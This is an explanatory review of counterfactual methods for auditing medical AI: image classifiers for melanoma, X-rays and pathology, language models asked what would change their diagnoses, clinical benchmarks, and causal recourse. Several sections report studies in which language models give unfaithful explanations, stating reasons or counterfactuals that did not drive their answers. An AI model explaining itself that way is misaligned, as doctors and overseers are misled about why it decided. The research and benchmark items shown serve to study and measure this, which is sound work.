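DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used counterfactual images to examine five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two came from the smartphone apps Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. DeepDerm reproduced a well-known academic model, ModelDerm was an academic model whose later version had approval for use in Europe, and the fifth imitated the winner of a 2020 competition. None performed satisfactorily on 282 photographs that were new to all of them. The study was released in May 2023 as *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, and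 the journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, followed in December.

The researchers trained ten GANs, one for each classifier on ordinary photographs and one for each on magnified images taken with a dermatoscope. Training each one took between a week and a month. From a single image, the GAN produced one version that the classifier scored as benign and another that it scored as malignant. The dermatologists compared the two versions with each other instead of with the original. If the GAN slightly blurred everything it produced, both versions would be blurred, so they would not mistake the blur for a sign of cancer.

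Two dermatologists first rejected pictures with visible faults. The researchers kept only lesions whose pictures passed for all five classifiers, leaving 100 magnified images and 92 ordinary photographs. The dermatologists then judged the pairs separately, in random order, without knowing which version was which. They said which picture looked more like melanoma and described every difference they saw, at first in their own words and later mostly from a list built from those descriptions.

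| What differed between the versions | Effect on the classifiers | Established sign for dermatologists? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on magnified images | Yes |
| Irregular network of pigment | More malignant for DeepDerm and both apps, on magnified images | Yes |
| Darker surrounding skin | More malignant on ordinary photographs, most often for the competition model | No |
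| Pinker surrounding skin | More benign for DeepDerm, more malignant for Scanoma | No |
| More textured surrounding skin | More benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | No |
| Hair | Usually more benign on magnified images, sometimes more malignant on ordinary photographs | No |

Lesion darkness was the most frequent difference for every classifier. ModelDerm had never trained on magnified images, which makes its reversed response less surprising. Some of the features in the lower rows might be medically relevant. Brown spots on the surrounding skin, which also affected predictions, can be a sign of sun exposure, a risk factor for melanoma. But it is hard to see a medical reason why the same pink tint would raise one classifier's estimate and lower another's.

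DeGrave and colleagues tested the pink tint without a generator. They used a standard colour formula to shift all 20,260 magnified images towards different tints and ran the classifiers again. Pinker images again lowered DeepDerm's estimate and raised Scanoma's. The largest effect of any colour shift was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, which ranges from 0 to 1. A phone camera's automatic colour correction makes similar changes, so the same mole could get a different result on another phone. This test is the strongest evidence in the study, but it covers only colour because the researchers had no reliable way to alter most of the other features individually.

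The darker surrounding skin is harder to interpret because it could reflect lighting, camera settings or the patient's skin colour, and the pictures don't show which. The competition model, which showed the effect most often, was trained only on images of light skin. If skin colour is the cause, the classifier would tend to give more false alarms for people with darker skin.

The pictures also helped to explain individual mistakes. Scanoma classified one harmless lesion as malignant partly because of its dark, irregular pigment, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have biopsied it too. It misclassified another harmless lesion partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves, a reason no dermatologist would accept.

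A feature may appear often in the pairs because it is easy to see or easy for the generator to draw, so its frequency does not measure how strongly it affects a prediction. The audit is therefore better at finding suspicious features than at ranking them. The dermatologists could also report only differences they could see and describe, so the classifier may still have used features missing from the list.

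### Adding a disease to a chest X-ray

In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) typed a finding, such as a mass in the right upper lung, and a diffusion model added it to a normal chest X-ray. This method starts from a chosen finding instead of searching for whatever would change a classifier's prediction. They then ran four published classifiers, each of which scores many findings, and checked whether the scores for other findings also changed.

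Adding a finding to an image also changed the scores for other findings in all four classifiers. Even in Ark+, which Cooke and colleagues found least reliant on shortcuts, an added lung mass raised the scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points, relative to the model's scores for the whole group of patients. The classifiers seem to have learned partly that ill people often have several conditions at once. This may be true on average, but a doctor could take a raised pneumonia score as a sign of infection when the classifier has only responded to a tumour.

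This conclusion depends on the generator adding only what the researchers asked for. Two readers examined 800 altered X-rays without knowing which findings had been requested. For the six findings that the study went on to use, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of the X-rays. But an enlarged heart also appeared in 92% of the X-rays meant to show fluid in the lungs, which makes medical sense because heart failure causes both, and in 35% to 50% of those meant to show something else. When a classifier's score for an enlarged heart rises after the generator adds a mass, the classifier may be correctly detecting an enlarged heart. The conclusion is more convincing for conditions that the readers seldom saw unless they had been requested, such as a hernia.

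Cooke and colleagues also trained a new classifier on altered X-rays, using the readers' observations to judge which extra findings each image probably contained. This classifier largely stopped raising its scores for absent findings, and it was more accurate on real X-rays than a similar one trained only on real images. But it tended to underestimate a second finding when one was already present, because each training image had only one requested finding.

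### Checking for changes the classifier never used

The enlarged hearts illustrate the main objection to these methods. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) point out that using a generator means using one black box to explain another. Suppose melanomas in the training images often have a ruler beside them, because doctors measure suspicious lesions. A generator that has learned this might darken a mole and also add a ruler. If the classifier responded only to the darker colour, a dermatologist comparing the pictures would wrongly conclude that it relies on rulers.

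DeGrave and colleagues traced this problem partly to the GAN method they had started from, Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration. Its discriminator compared each generated picture with real images that had received a similar score from the classifier. A malignant version with a ruler would look more like the real high-scoring images, so training rewarded adding the ruler even if it had no effect on the score. They changed the discriminator to compare generated pictures with real images of any score. Training also required the GAN to turn the altered picture back into the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

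Researchers check altered images in several ways. The simplest is a validity test, which runs the classifier on the altered image to see whether the prediction changes. But the mole with the ruler would pass this test, because the darker colour alone is enough to change the prediction.

Another check is whether the picture still shows the same patient. Xing and colleagues have the generator reproduce an image with nothing changed, and make a change and then undo it. Both results should match the original. Cooke and colleagues compared their altered X-rays with real follow-up X-rays of people who later developed the disease. The altered X-rays resembled the patient's first X-ray more than another person's X-ray did. Whether they resembled the first X-ray more than the real follow-up did depended on which of three networks measured the similarity, so a single similarity score is weak evidence.

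A third check uses an independent classifier, whose prediction should also move towards the new diagnosis. Žigutytė and colleagues tried this with a classifier that detects microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair, in bowel cancer. The predictions of three other classifiers changed in the same direction. But all three had trained on the same patients' slides and could share a shortcut, such as relying on one hospital's way of staining tissue. Disagreement would also be hard to interpret, because if the first classifier relies on a shortcut that the others don't use, an accurate counterfactual would change only the first classifier's prediction.

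Some of MoPaDi's pictures visibly changed colour, so the classifier might have been responding to staining rather than tissue. To separate the two, the researchers made hybrid pictures that combined the original tissue with the new colours, or the new tissue with the original colours. Altering a picture towards instability raised the classifier's score by a median of 8.9. Tissue structure accounted for a median of 7.4 and staining for 1.1. The split is approximate because the method for swapping colours is imperfect, but the large gap suggests that the classifier relies mainly on tissue.

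Blinded experts can judge whether the images look real. Three pathologists and a trainee looked at 300 squares of tissue, half of them generated by MoPaDi, and mistook 41.7% of the generated ones for real. The generated images were therefore often convincing, but not indistinguishable from real tissue. Readers rated 93% of Cooke and colleagues' X-rays as realistic, but they saw no real X-rays for comparison, which probably made the figure too high. Realism also doesn't show much about whether the classifier used a change, since a perfectly drawn ruler would look real either way.

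The most direct way to test whether a classifier relies on a suspected feature is to change only that feature with ordinary image editing and run the classifier again. DeGrave and colleagues did this with colour, and Huang and colleagues did it with the green dots they drew on skin images for DDxBasis. The test only works for features that a simple program can add or remove.

He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, raise a different objection, that images generated under a classifier's guidance inherit its shortcuts. Without using the classifier, their GAN learns from two sets of images, such as brain scans with and without tumours, which features the sets share and which belong to only one. It then swaps the distinctive features. This may help a student learn what a tumour looks like, but it can't explain a particular classifier's prediction or show the classifier's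 shortcuts, which an audit needs to find.

### LeapFactual

Cao and colleagues designed LeapFactual to fix weaknesses in two older approaches. One approach searches the generator's internal space until the prediction changes. This search can stall because the signal that guides it fades, and it tends to stop at a borderline image that hardly resembles the new class. The other approach, which DeGrave and colleagues used, trains the generator on the classifier's predictions, so each classifier needs its own generator.

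LeapFactual keeps an existing generator and adds a flow-based model that learns from the classifier's labels. The flow first runs backwards under the current label, which removes information related to that label, and then forwards under the target label, which adds information related to the new one. With a handwritten 7, the backward run would remove what makes it a 7 and keep the handwriting, and the forward run would turn it into a 9 in the same hand. The method does this in small steps and checks the prediction after each one. An optional last stage adds more information than it removes, which pushes the image past the classifier's threshold towards a typical member of the new class.

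In a test on handwritten digits, 98.7% of LeapFactual's pictures reached the target class, compared with 82.8% for a search and 94.2% for a generator trained on the classifier's predictions. A second test, on galaxy photographs, examined the optional stage, which pushes pictures past the threshold. A classifier trained on a fifth of the data was 81.1% accurate. Adding ordinary counterfactuals to its training images lowered accuracy to 79.7%, apparently because those pictures stopped at the threshold and were mislabelled. Adding the ones pushed further raised accuracy to 82.4%.

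That extra push makes the image less useful for auditing a classifier, because it no longer shows the smallest change that would have altered the prediction. The flow also learns whatever tends to accompany a label, so it could add the ruler along with the darker mole. Cao and colleagues' main experiments used digits, galaxies and faces, so the benefits for medical images are untested.

### Building the picture without a generator

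Kelly and colleagues' September 2026 method avoids the objection about generators by not using one. For each image the classifier has labelled as diseased, a program covers parts of the image in many combinations to find a small set of pixels that is enough on its own to produce that label. In the stricter version, covering those pixels must also remove the label.

To explain why a new scan was classified as healthy, the program picks the most similar diseased image and takes the pixel values from its set. It gradually moves the pixels in a small patch of the new scan towards those values until the prediction changes. If that fails, it tries a larger patch. Finally, it smooths the patch's edges. The same scan always gives the same result, and an auditor can trace every change to a particular image.

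The stricter version changed the prediction for 85% of 560 brain scans and 67% of 277 skin images while staying within a set distance of the original, though the limit was looser for the skin images. When the researchers allowed larger changes, a GAN and a diffusion model succeeded on more of the skin images, but they often replaced much of the picture. The GAN's pictures were also far more alike than the originals, which suggests that it had learned a single alteration that worked on almost any image.

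Changing only one patch, and using only values from real images, prevents the invisible noise that spoils a pixel-by-pixel search, but the patch may not look like disease. Kelly and colleagues accept this, because a meaningless patch that produces a diagnosis of tumour reveals a fault in the classifier. The method also needs a varied set of diseased images, and it explains only why a scan was not labelled as diseased. A radiologist who can see a tumour that the classifier missed could restrict the search to that spot and find out how much more the image would have had to change for the classifier to detect it. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find the pictures useful.

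## Asking a language model what would change its diagnosis

A doctor can describe a case to a language model in ordinary words, get a diagnosis, and then ask what would have changed it, without a search program or an image generator. Suppose the doctor describes the collapse patient, with jerking limbs, open eyes and a bitten tongue, and the model diagnoses an epileptic seizure. The doctor asks what would have made it choose syncope instead. The model replies that it would have chosen syncope if the patient had turned pale beforehand and had not bitten their tongue. This counterfactual explanation is medically sound, but those changes may not actually have changed the model's diagnosis.

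### The explanation is another output

A language model writes its reply one word or part of a word at a time, predicting each from the text so far. It answers the doctor's second question the same way, with the longer conversation as its input. This process doesn't guarantee that the second answer reports what led to "seizure" in the first. The model has learned from many textbook passages on telling seizures from faints, so it could write the sentence about pallor and the tongue even if the jerking alone had determined its first answer.

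*Walk the Talk?* (2025) tested whether models' explanations mention the findings that affect their answers to medical licensing exam questions. The researchers removed findings from a question, collected 50 responses, and compared each finding's effect on the answer with how often the explanations mentioned it. GPT-3.5's explanations scored a moderate 0.50 for faithfulness, with a plausible range of 0.18 to 0.77. In one question put to newer models, the patient's mental status on arrival had one of the largest effects on a model's answer, but its explanations seldom mentioned it. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that correct clinical answers often had less faithful explanations than incorrect ones.

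Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, suggest that models lack this knowledge because standard training methods reward them for knowing about the world but never for predicting how they would behave in a separate conversation. They read 30 reasoning traces that a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 produced while looking for a counterfactual. The model often wrote about the decision boundary as if it belonged to some other model, and it did not check whether the change would alter its own answer.

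The doctor's question should also name the alternative. In *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’*, Besch and Gerstenberg gave people and four language models 15 short stories, each ending in a question such as "Why did Sally open the window?" This could mean why Sally rather than Frank, why she opened it rather than leaving it shut, or why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead. GPT-5.2 picked the most common human reading in 10 of the 15 stories, Llama 3.1 70B in 12, and two smaller models in six and five. The stories were not medical, but adding three words, as in "Why seizure rather than syncope?", tells the model which alternative the doctor means.

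### Making the change and asking again

Anyone can check a model's stated counterfactual without seeing inside the model:

1. Describe the case and note the diagnosis.
2. Ask for the smallest change to the case that would lead to a named alternative.
3. Make that change to the description and leave everything else alone.
4. Open a new session, enter the changed case, and see whether the model now gives the alternative.

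As with a search program, validity is the share of cases in which it does.

The new session matters because the earlier conversation can influence the second answer. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven open models with and without the earlier conversation in context. When Llama 3.3 70B predicted people's incomes, 67% of its counterfactuals were valid in a fresh session and 99% with the earlier conversation in context. In the second case, the model may have been repeating its earlier claim that "this person would earn more". But on a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, the same model's validity was lower with the conversation in context (77%) than in a fresh session (90%).

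Answers can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with medicine. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that spacing, capital letters and punctuation can be enough. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, revealed the findings of 1,050 published cases one at a time to nine models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, which could diagnose or wait after each. They then shuffled the order of the early findings without altering any of them. Between 29% and 53% of the outcomes changed, depending on the model. (An outcome also counted as changed if the model gave a diagnosis in one order and none in the other.)

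A fair test therefore also re-enters the unchanged case several times. If the model answers "syncope" in one session out of ten for the original collapse patient and in nine out of ten for the changed one, the stated change clearly matters. If the counts were four and five, asking about the changed case only once might have seemed to confirm an almost worthless explanation.

Someone other than the model can also choose what to change in the case. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) removes the findings that a model's reasoning mentions and checks whether the answer changes. It reports systematic unfaithfulness in three leading commercial models. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) makes re-asking part of the diagnosis. A language model picks a group of findings that supports the current diagnosis, reverses or weakens them ("fever present" becomes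 "no fever"), and submits the edited case for a second assessment.

### Counterfactuals that overshoot or fall short

A counterfactual can pass the re-asking test and still be a poor explanation, because the change may be far larger than necessary. Mayne and colleagues measured this using very simple cases. One of their three tasks was to predict heart disease from age, sex, systolic blood pressure and cholesterol. They asked each model about all 1,936 combinations of values, so they knew the smallest change to each record that would alter the model's prediction.

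When asked only for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave a valid one that changed the inputs much more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 gave a valid counterfactual every time, but on heart disease it overshot the smallest sufficient change by an average of half the distance between the most extreme records. In 34% of cases it set the inputs to their highest or lowest possible values. Telling a doctor that someone with the lowest possible value for every input would be at low risk doesn't explain why a particular patient is at high risk.

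When asked for the smallest possible change, the models tended to make changes too small to alter the prediction. Validity for o3 fell to about 40%, and it found the exact nearest record for only 17.5% of heart disease cases. The other six models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, showed the same trade-off between validity and minimality, and none reliably achieved both.

Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this, since o3 could pick the closest of four records every time. Inconsistent predictions don't explain it either. When the researchers reworded the prediction task 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording. Telling DeepSeek-R1 to predict its own answers as it went raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

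A doctor can allow for the overshoot by testing values between the patient's own and the one the model gives. Suppose a model rates a man with a systolic pressure of 135 as high risk and gives 110 as a value that would have made him low risk. If the model rates him low risk at 130 in a new session, 110 was valid but made him seem further from the threshold than he was.

Larger models seem to give valid counterfactuals more often. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models, with between one billion and just over 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and pairs of sentences. Validity rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link with general ability, but they tested no very small models, since their open models started at 27 billion parameters.

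Kalyvas and colleagues also found that asking a model to identify its reasons before editing the text can make the resulting explanations less accurate. The edits became smaller and more closely matched the words that human annotators had marked as important, but they changed the model's own prediction less often. Someone who judges explanations by reading them could therefore prefer the ones that describe the model less well.

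Much stronger models have since replaced all the models used in these two studies. The study by Kalyvas and colleagues dates from September 2026 but used the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, so it doesn't settle whether the trade-off persists in current flagship models.

### Counterfactual fragility on medical exam questions

Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi applied the test to medicine in *Beyond Accuracy* (September 2026). They gave six models 150 questions from MedQA, which are written in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered a question, was asked for the smallest realistic change to the case that would make a different option correct, and then answered the changed version. A counterfactual counted as valid if the model's answer changed to the target option and the change to the case was plausible and limited.

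One valid example concerned a loading dose of heparin, a drug that prevents clotting, for a patient weighing 50 kg. The correct dose was 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units, and the target answer was 3,000. MedGemma, Google's medical model, changed the weight to 100 kg, which doubles the dose. In an invalid example, GPT-4o mini had to change the most specific finding for a young man with signs of Crohn's disease. It changed the patient's sex to female, which left the answer the same.

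Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid. In 57% of the failures the answer did not change, as with the young woman. In 26% the model changed too much of the case, and in 15% it restated the target answer without changing any clinical facts.

| Model | Correct answers | Valid counterfactuals | Answers changed by a demographic prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87.1% | 63.3% | 16.0% |
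| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9% | 25.3% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 81.6% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 24.7% | 30.7% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9% | 10.7% | 48.7% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55.0% | 18.0% | 59.3% |

Exam scores are a poor guide to whether a model can say what would change its answer. In the table, DeepSeek answered about four in five questions correctly but could do this only one time in ten.

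The test was harsher than a doctor's question would be, because the target was the first other option on the list, whereas a doctor would ask about a diagnosis that was a real possibility. Another option in the heparin question was 30 units, which, by weight alone, would suit only a 1 kg patient. The scoring is also open to doubt, because GPT-4o mini judged the plausibility of most of the changes, including its own, and no clinician checked them. Most of the six models are small or old, so the 25.3% is weak evidence about the best current ones.

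The study's second test put a description such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" before the same question. Six versions covered men and women described as White, Black or Hispanic. The answer differed from the answer to the plain question in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, or 20.3%. This is hard to reconcile with the six rates in the last column of the table, which average 36%, because each model accounted for the same number of comparisons. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues do not explain the difference.

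The descriptions also contradicted some cases. One question about a 25-year-old woman with double vision began by introducing a 45-year-old white male, and MedGemma's answer changed. We can't tell whether race, sex, age or the contradiction itself was responsible. The models' answers also involved some randomness, and the count does not subtract the changes that would have happened without a prefix. So the result is good evidence that irrelevant text can change these models' answers, but much weaker evidence of how much they depend on race or sex.

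### MedEinst swaps the finding that should decide

Besides testing a model's account of itself, researchers can test whether its diagnosis responds to the finding that a doctor would say matters. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases to test this. The name comes from the Einstellung effect, the habit of sticking with a familiar solution when the problem has changed.

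The case pairs come from a public dataset of patient descriptions, limited to those in which the probabilities of the true diagnosis and its closest rival were within half a percentage point of each other. A language model turned each description into a first-person account. The program then replaced the detail that favoured the true diagnosis with one typical of the rival and left everything else unchanged. Three models judged the results, and a pair was kept only if at least two agreed that the edited case pointed to the rival. Four physicians reviewed a sample of 1,500 pairs and found 96.1% of them sound.

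In one pair, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden, knife-like chest pain and is short of breath. In the original, he once had a collapsed lung, and the answer is another collapsed lung. In the edited version, he once had a deep vein thrombosis (a clot in a deep vein) instead, and the answer becomes pulmonary embolism (a clot that has travelled to the lungs). Both versions mention relatives with collapsed lungs, which could lead the model to keep the first answer.

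The main measure is the trap rate, which is how often a model that diagnosed the original case correctly gave the same diagnosis for the edited case. Chen and colleagues tested ten general models, five medical models and two systems that combine several model instances. The table shows selected results.

| Model | Original case right | Both cases right | Trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% |
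| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 11.3% | 46.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 40.9% | 11.7% | 53.9% |
| Baichuan-M2 32B (medical) | 45.0% | 7.2% | 66.1% |

Out of every 100 pairs, GPT-5 got about 54 of the original cases right. On the edited versions of those 54, it kept the old diagnosis in 28, switched to the new one in 16, and gave another answer in 10. In more than a third of its errors, its reasoning never mentioned the finding that had changed.

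These results are bad, but the cases were near-ties by design, which is probably why even the best model missed almost half of the originals. A young smoker with a family history of collapsed lungs could still have a collapsed lung despite an old clot, and a doctor would order a scan before choosing. The physicians checked the pairs but did not diagnose the cases, so there is no human score for comparison. GPT-5 was also one of the three judges, so it probably accepted many of the diagnoses that it failed to reach unprompted. If so, asking a model about a specific alternative diagnosis may bring out evidence that an open question would not.

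*MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on newer models. Three clinicians wrote 217 pairs of cases about mothers and children, again changing as little as possible to alter the diagnosis. The trap rate was 25.6% for GPT-5.4 and 25.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The formula is stricter than MedEinst's because it counts any wrong answer to the edited case, not only the old diagnosis. By that formula, GPT-5's rate on MedEinst would be 71%. The newer models are probably better at noticing the change, but MamaBench did not select near-ties, so easier cases could account for some of the gap. Stronger models have come out since.

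### Searching for the likely diagnosis and its closest mimic

Many medical systems look up documents before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, but this can also hide the deciding finding. The search turns the case and each document into lists of numbers and picks the documents whose numbers are most similar to the case's. Adewuyi and colleagues note that the two cases in a pair score about 0.94 for similarity, where 1 is identical, so the search returns nearly the same documents for both. Claude Sonnet 4.6's trap rate fell from 25.8% to 20.3% with the combination of extra searches on findings that the first results had covered poorly and instructions on how to weigh the evidence.

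A method from April 2026 builds the comparison into the search. In contrastive hypothesis retrieval, which Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe in *Ruling Out to Rule In*, a language model first writes two short passages. One describes the likely answer. The other describes its closest mimic, including why a clinician might suspect it and what rules it out. The program then scores every document:

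score = similarity to the likely answer − λ × similarity to the mimic

When the weight λ is 1, a document with a similarity of 0.80 to the likely answer and 0.60 to the mimic scores 0.20. A document with similarities of 0.75 and 0.85 scores −0.10 and ranks lower.

One test question describes a man with Parkinson's disease whose symptoms improve on an antiviral drug. The answer is amantadine, which began as an antiviral. A search on the likely diagnosis alone returned reports such as one about an HIV patient who became rigid and shaky after taking a new drug. The model then chose ribavirin, a better-known antiviral. The mimic passage described viral encephalitis, a brain infection that can look like Parkinson's. Subtracting it brought up documents on the right drug, and the model answered correctly.

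Kim and colleagues compared the method with ordinary search and four other ways of improving it. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of medical questions.

| Model that answers | Ordinary search | Best rival method | Contrastive retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 38.2% | 50.9% | 55.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 61.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.9% | 63.8% | 68.1% |

The method outperforms the best alternative by four to eight points. When the two passages are nearly the same, the subtraction also removes useful evidence, so a later version lowers λ as the passages become more similar. This change raised the average for Llama 3 by up to another 4.8 points.

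All three answering models are small, and even with the method they got only about half of the MedQA questions right. GPT-4o mini scored 79% on Deb Purkayastha and colleagues' sample of the same collection. A stronger model has less room to improve with better documents, and Kim and colleagues did not test one. Also, the much larger Qwen 2.5 72B was given the answer options when it wrote the two passages, so part of the gain over an ordinary search may come from the passages leading the smaller model to the larger model's answer.

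The mimic passage is close to what a doctor wants from a contrastive answer, since it names a competing diagnosis and gives the features that rule it out. One physician rated a sample of these passages. Of the 47 left after excluding cases in which the likely answer was itself invalid, nine named the most important alternative, 30 named a plausible but less challenging one, and eight were poor. Accuracy was highest with the best mimics (six of nine, against three of eight with the poor ones), but the numbers are too small to rely on.

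A display that showed the doctor these passages would need a warning, because one model writes them and another chooses the answer. The passages could be medically excellent and still give reasons that the answering model never used. To check whether it used them, the doctor would have to remove the feature that supposedly rules out the mimic and ask the answering model again.

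## Checking whether a counterfactual can be read as treatment advice

The ward model would not have set off the alarm if the 80-year-old had been breathing 19 times a minute instead of 28. A doctor could slow the patient's breathing within minutes with a strong sedative. The predicted risk would fall from 60% to 28%, but the patient might die. Fast breathing is often how the body gets rid of carbon dioxide when acid builds up in the blood, and a sedative would prevent this.

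A model counterfactual describes what the model would have output for other data, while a patient counterfactual describes what would have happened to the patient under other circumstances. For example, it is true that the model would have given 28% at a breathing rate of 19, but the formula provides no evidence that the patient would have been safer at that rate.

Treating the cause of a patient's high lactate, such as an infection, might well help, but the model does not show this. Lactate's weight of 0.5 reflects only that patients with higher lactate deteriorated more often. The score depends on the recorded value, so it would fall just as far if a nurse entered 1.5 by mistake.

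### Why a predictive weight is not an effect

Some inputs are markers, meaning the illness produces them and changing them does not change the illness. Others predict the outcome because of confounding, where something else affects both the input and the outcome. For example, yellow fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, so washing the fingers does not prevent cancer.

An input can also record treatment that the patient has already had. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, the review of sepsis models, warns that vasopressor dose and mechanical ventilation may predict death because of how ill the patients are or why doctors chose the treatment. Vasopressors raise dangerously low blood pressure, and the sickest patients get the most. A search could correctly report that a model would have predicted survival at half the dose, but halving the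 dose could kill the patient. Sedatives raise the same problem. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* describes a model built on 52,554 intensive care patients with *E. coli* infections, in which sedative use was among the most influential predictors. That may be due more to which patients need sedation than to the effects of sedatives.

### Asthma and pneumonia

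*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, a mid-1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced rules that people could read, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent people with asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment brought their risk of dying below that of other pneumonia patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to send home could have chosen people who survived only because hospitals admitted them.

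Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, but the researchers chose logistic regression for use with patients. They knew how to correct the asthma problem in a neural network, but could not tell what other patterns like it the network had learned. It might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, if pregnant women also received more aggressive care. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see the weight and change it by hand.

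Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate but still readable model on 14,199 patients from the same project. It learned the asthma pattern again, and also predicted lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. They could edit all three terms in the model, but the right values had to come from medical knowledge because the data did not contain them.

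Whether the asthma weight is an error depends on what the model is used for. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) called the unrepaired model good for health insurance providers but said it needed repair before use in treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under their usual care, while a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without that care.

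### Pearl's three steps on the ward patient

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, gave a procedure for working out what would have happened to an individual. It needs a structural causal model, which has rules like those in Miller's definition, plus a term for everything about the individual that the rules leave out. Suppose that the ward patient has an infection, that tests put its severity at 5 out of 10, and that these invented rules hold:

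- lactate = 1.0 + 0.4 × severity + the patient's own lactate term
- breathing rate = 14 + 3 × lactate + the patient's own breathing term
- true log-odds of deteriorating = −3.6 + 0.8 × severity + 0.1 × breaths a minute suppressed by a sedative

The true risk is 60%, the same as the ward model's prediction. Pearl's steps then show what a sedative would do:

1. Abduction uses the patient's record to work out the individual terms. The rules give a lactate of 3.0 for this severity, and the patient has 4.0, so the lactate term is 1.0. They give a breathing rate of 26 for that lactate, and the patient has 28, so the breathing term is 2.
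2. Action replaces the rule for the variable that someone changes with its new value. Here the breathing rate becomes 19, whatever the lactate.
3. Prediction recalculates everything else, keeping the patient's own terms. Severity is still 5 and lactate still 4.0. The nine suppressed breaths add 0.9 to the true log-odds, which rise to 1.3, a risk of 79%.

The table shows the same calculation for two other actions, filtering lactate out of the blood with a machine and giving an antibiotic that reduces the infection's severity to 2.

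| Action | Lactate | Breathing rate | Ward model's output | Patient's true risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 28 | 60% | 60% |
| Sedative | 4.0 | 19 | 28% | 79% |
| Filtering out lactate | 1.5 | 20.5 | 12% | 60% |
| Antibiotic | 2.8 | 24.4 | 32% | 12% |

The sedative and the filter both switch off the alarm without helping the patient. The antibiotic cuts the true risk to 12%, but the alarm still sounds because this patient's lactate and breathing rate are higher than the infection explains. Abduction captures this excess. For an average 80-year-old with an infection of severity 2, the ward model would give 12%.

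These results depend on the rules being correct. Some patients deteriorate because their breathing muscles tire, and for them fast breathing is itself a danger that a ventilator can relieve. A causal model of those patients would need a different third rule, and the ward model's data could fit either version. As Richens, Lee and Johri (2020) note in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning*, data alone cannot in general determine a patient counterfactual, so causal assumptions are also needed.

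### Recourse by intervention

Early research on this problem was mostly about loans. Algorithmic recourse means the actions a person can take to reverse an unfavourable automated decision. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) argues that a counterfactual explanation shows people where they need to get to but not how to get there.

In their example, a bank lends to anyone whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 falls short by $25,000. The nearest counterfactual adds $5,000 to the savings. But people save 30% of their salary, so a $10,000 raise would also add $3,000 to the savings, just enough to qualify. By the researchers' measure, the raise takes about half as much effort as adding $5,000 to the savings directly.

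Ignoring causes can also produce advice that fails. A farming team might move its paddy uphill because a model would have predicted a better rice harvest at a higher altitude. But higher ground is also colder, which might leave the prediction unchanged. Karimi and colleagues prove that if the inputs named in a counterfactual affect other inputs, changing only the named ones will not, in general, produce the record it describes.

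Their method therefore searches over actions instead of records. For each possible action, it runs Pearl's three steps, then picks the least burdensome action that changes the prediction. The method can also represent how an action works. Injected insulin adds to what the body makes without switching off the body's own regulation, so the model should add the dose to the patient's insulin level instead of fixing the level at a chosen value. The method can also restrict the order of actions, for instance by allowing heart surgery only after drugs have controlled the patient's blood pressure.

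In a test on 50 people whom a credit model rated as risky, the actions suggested by earlier methods required on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another. The researchers estimated the causal rules from the data, using an assumed causal diagram. They acknowledge that the true causal model is rarely known, and suggest calling the existing explanations "contrastive" instead of "counterfactual".

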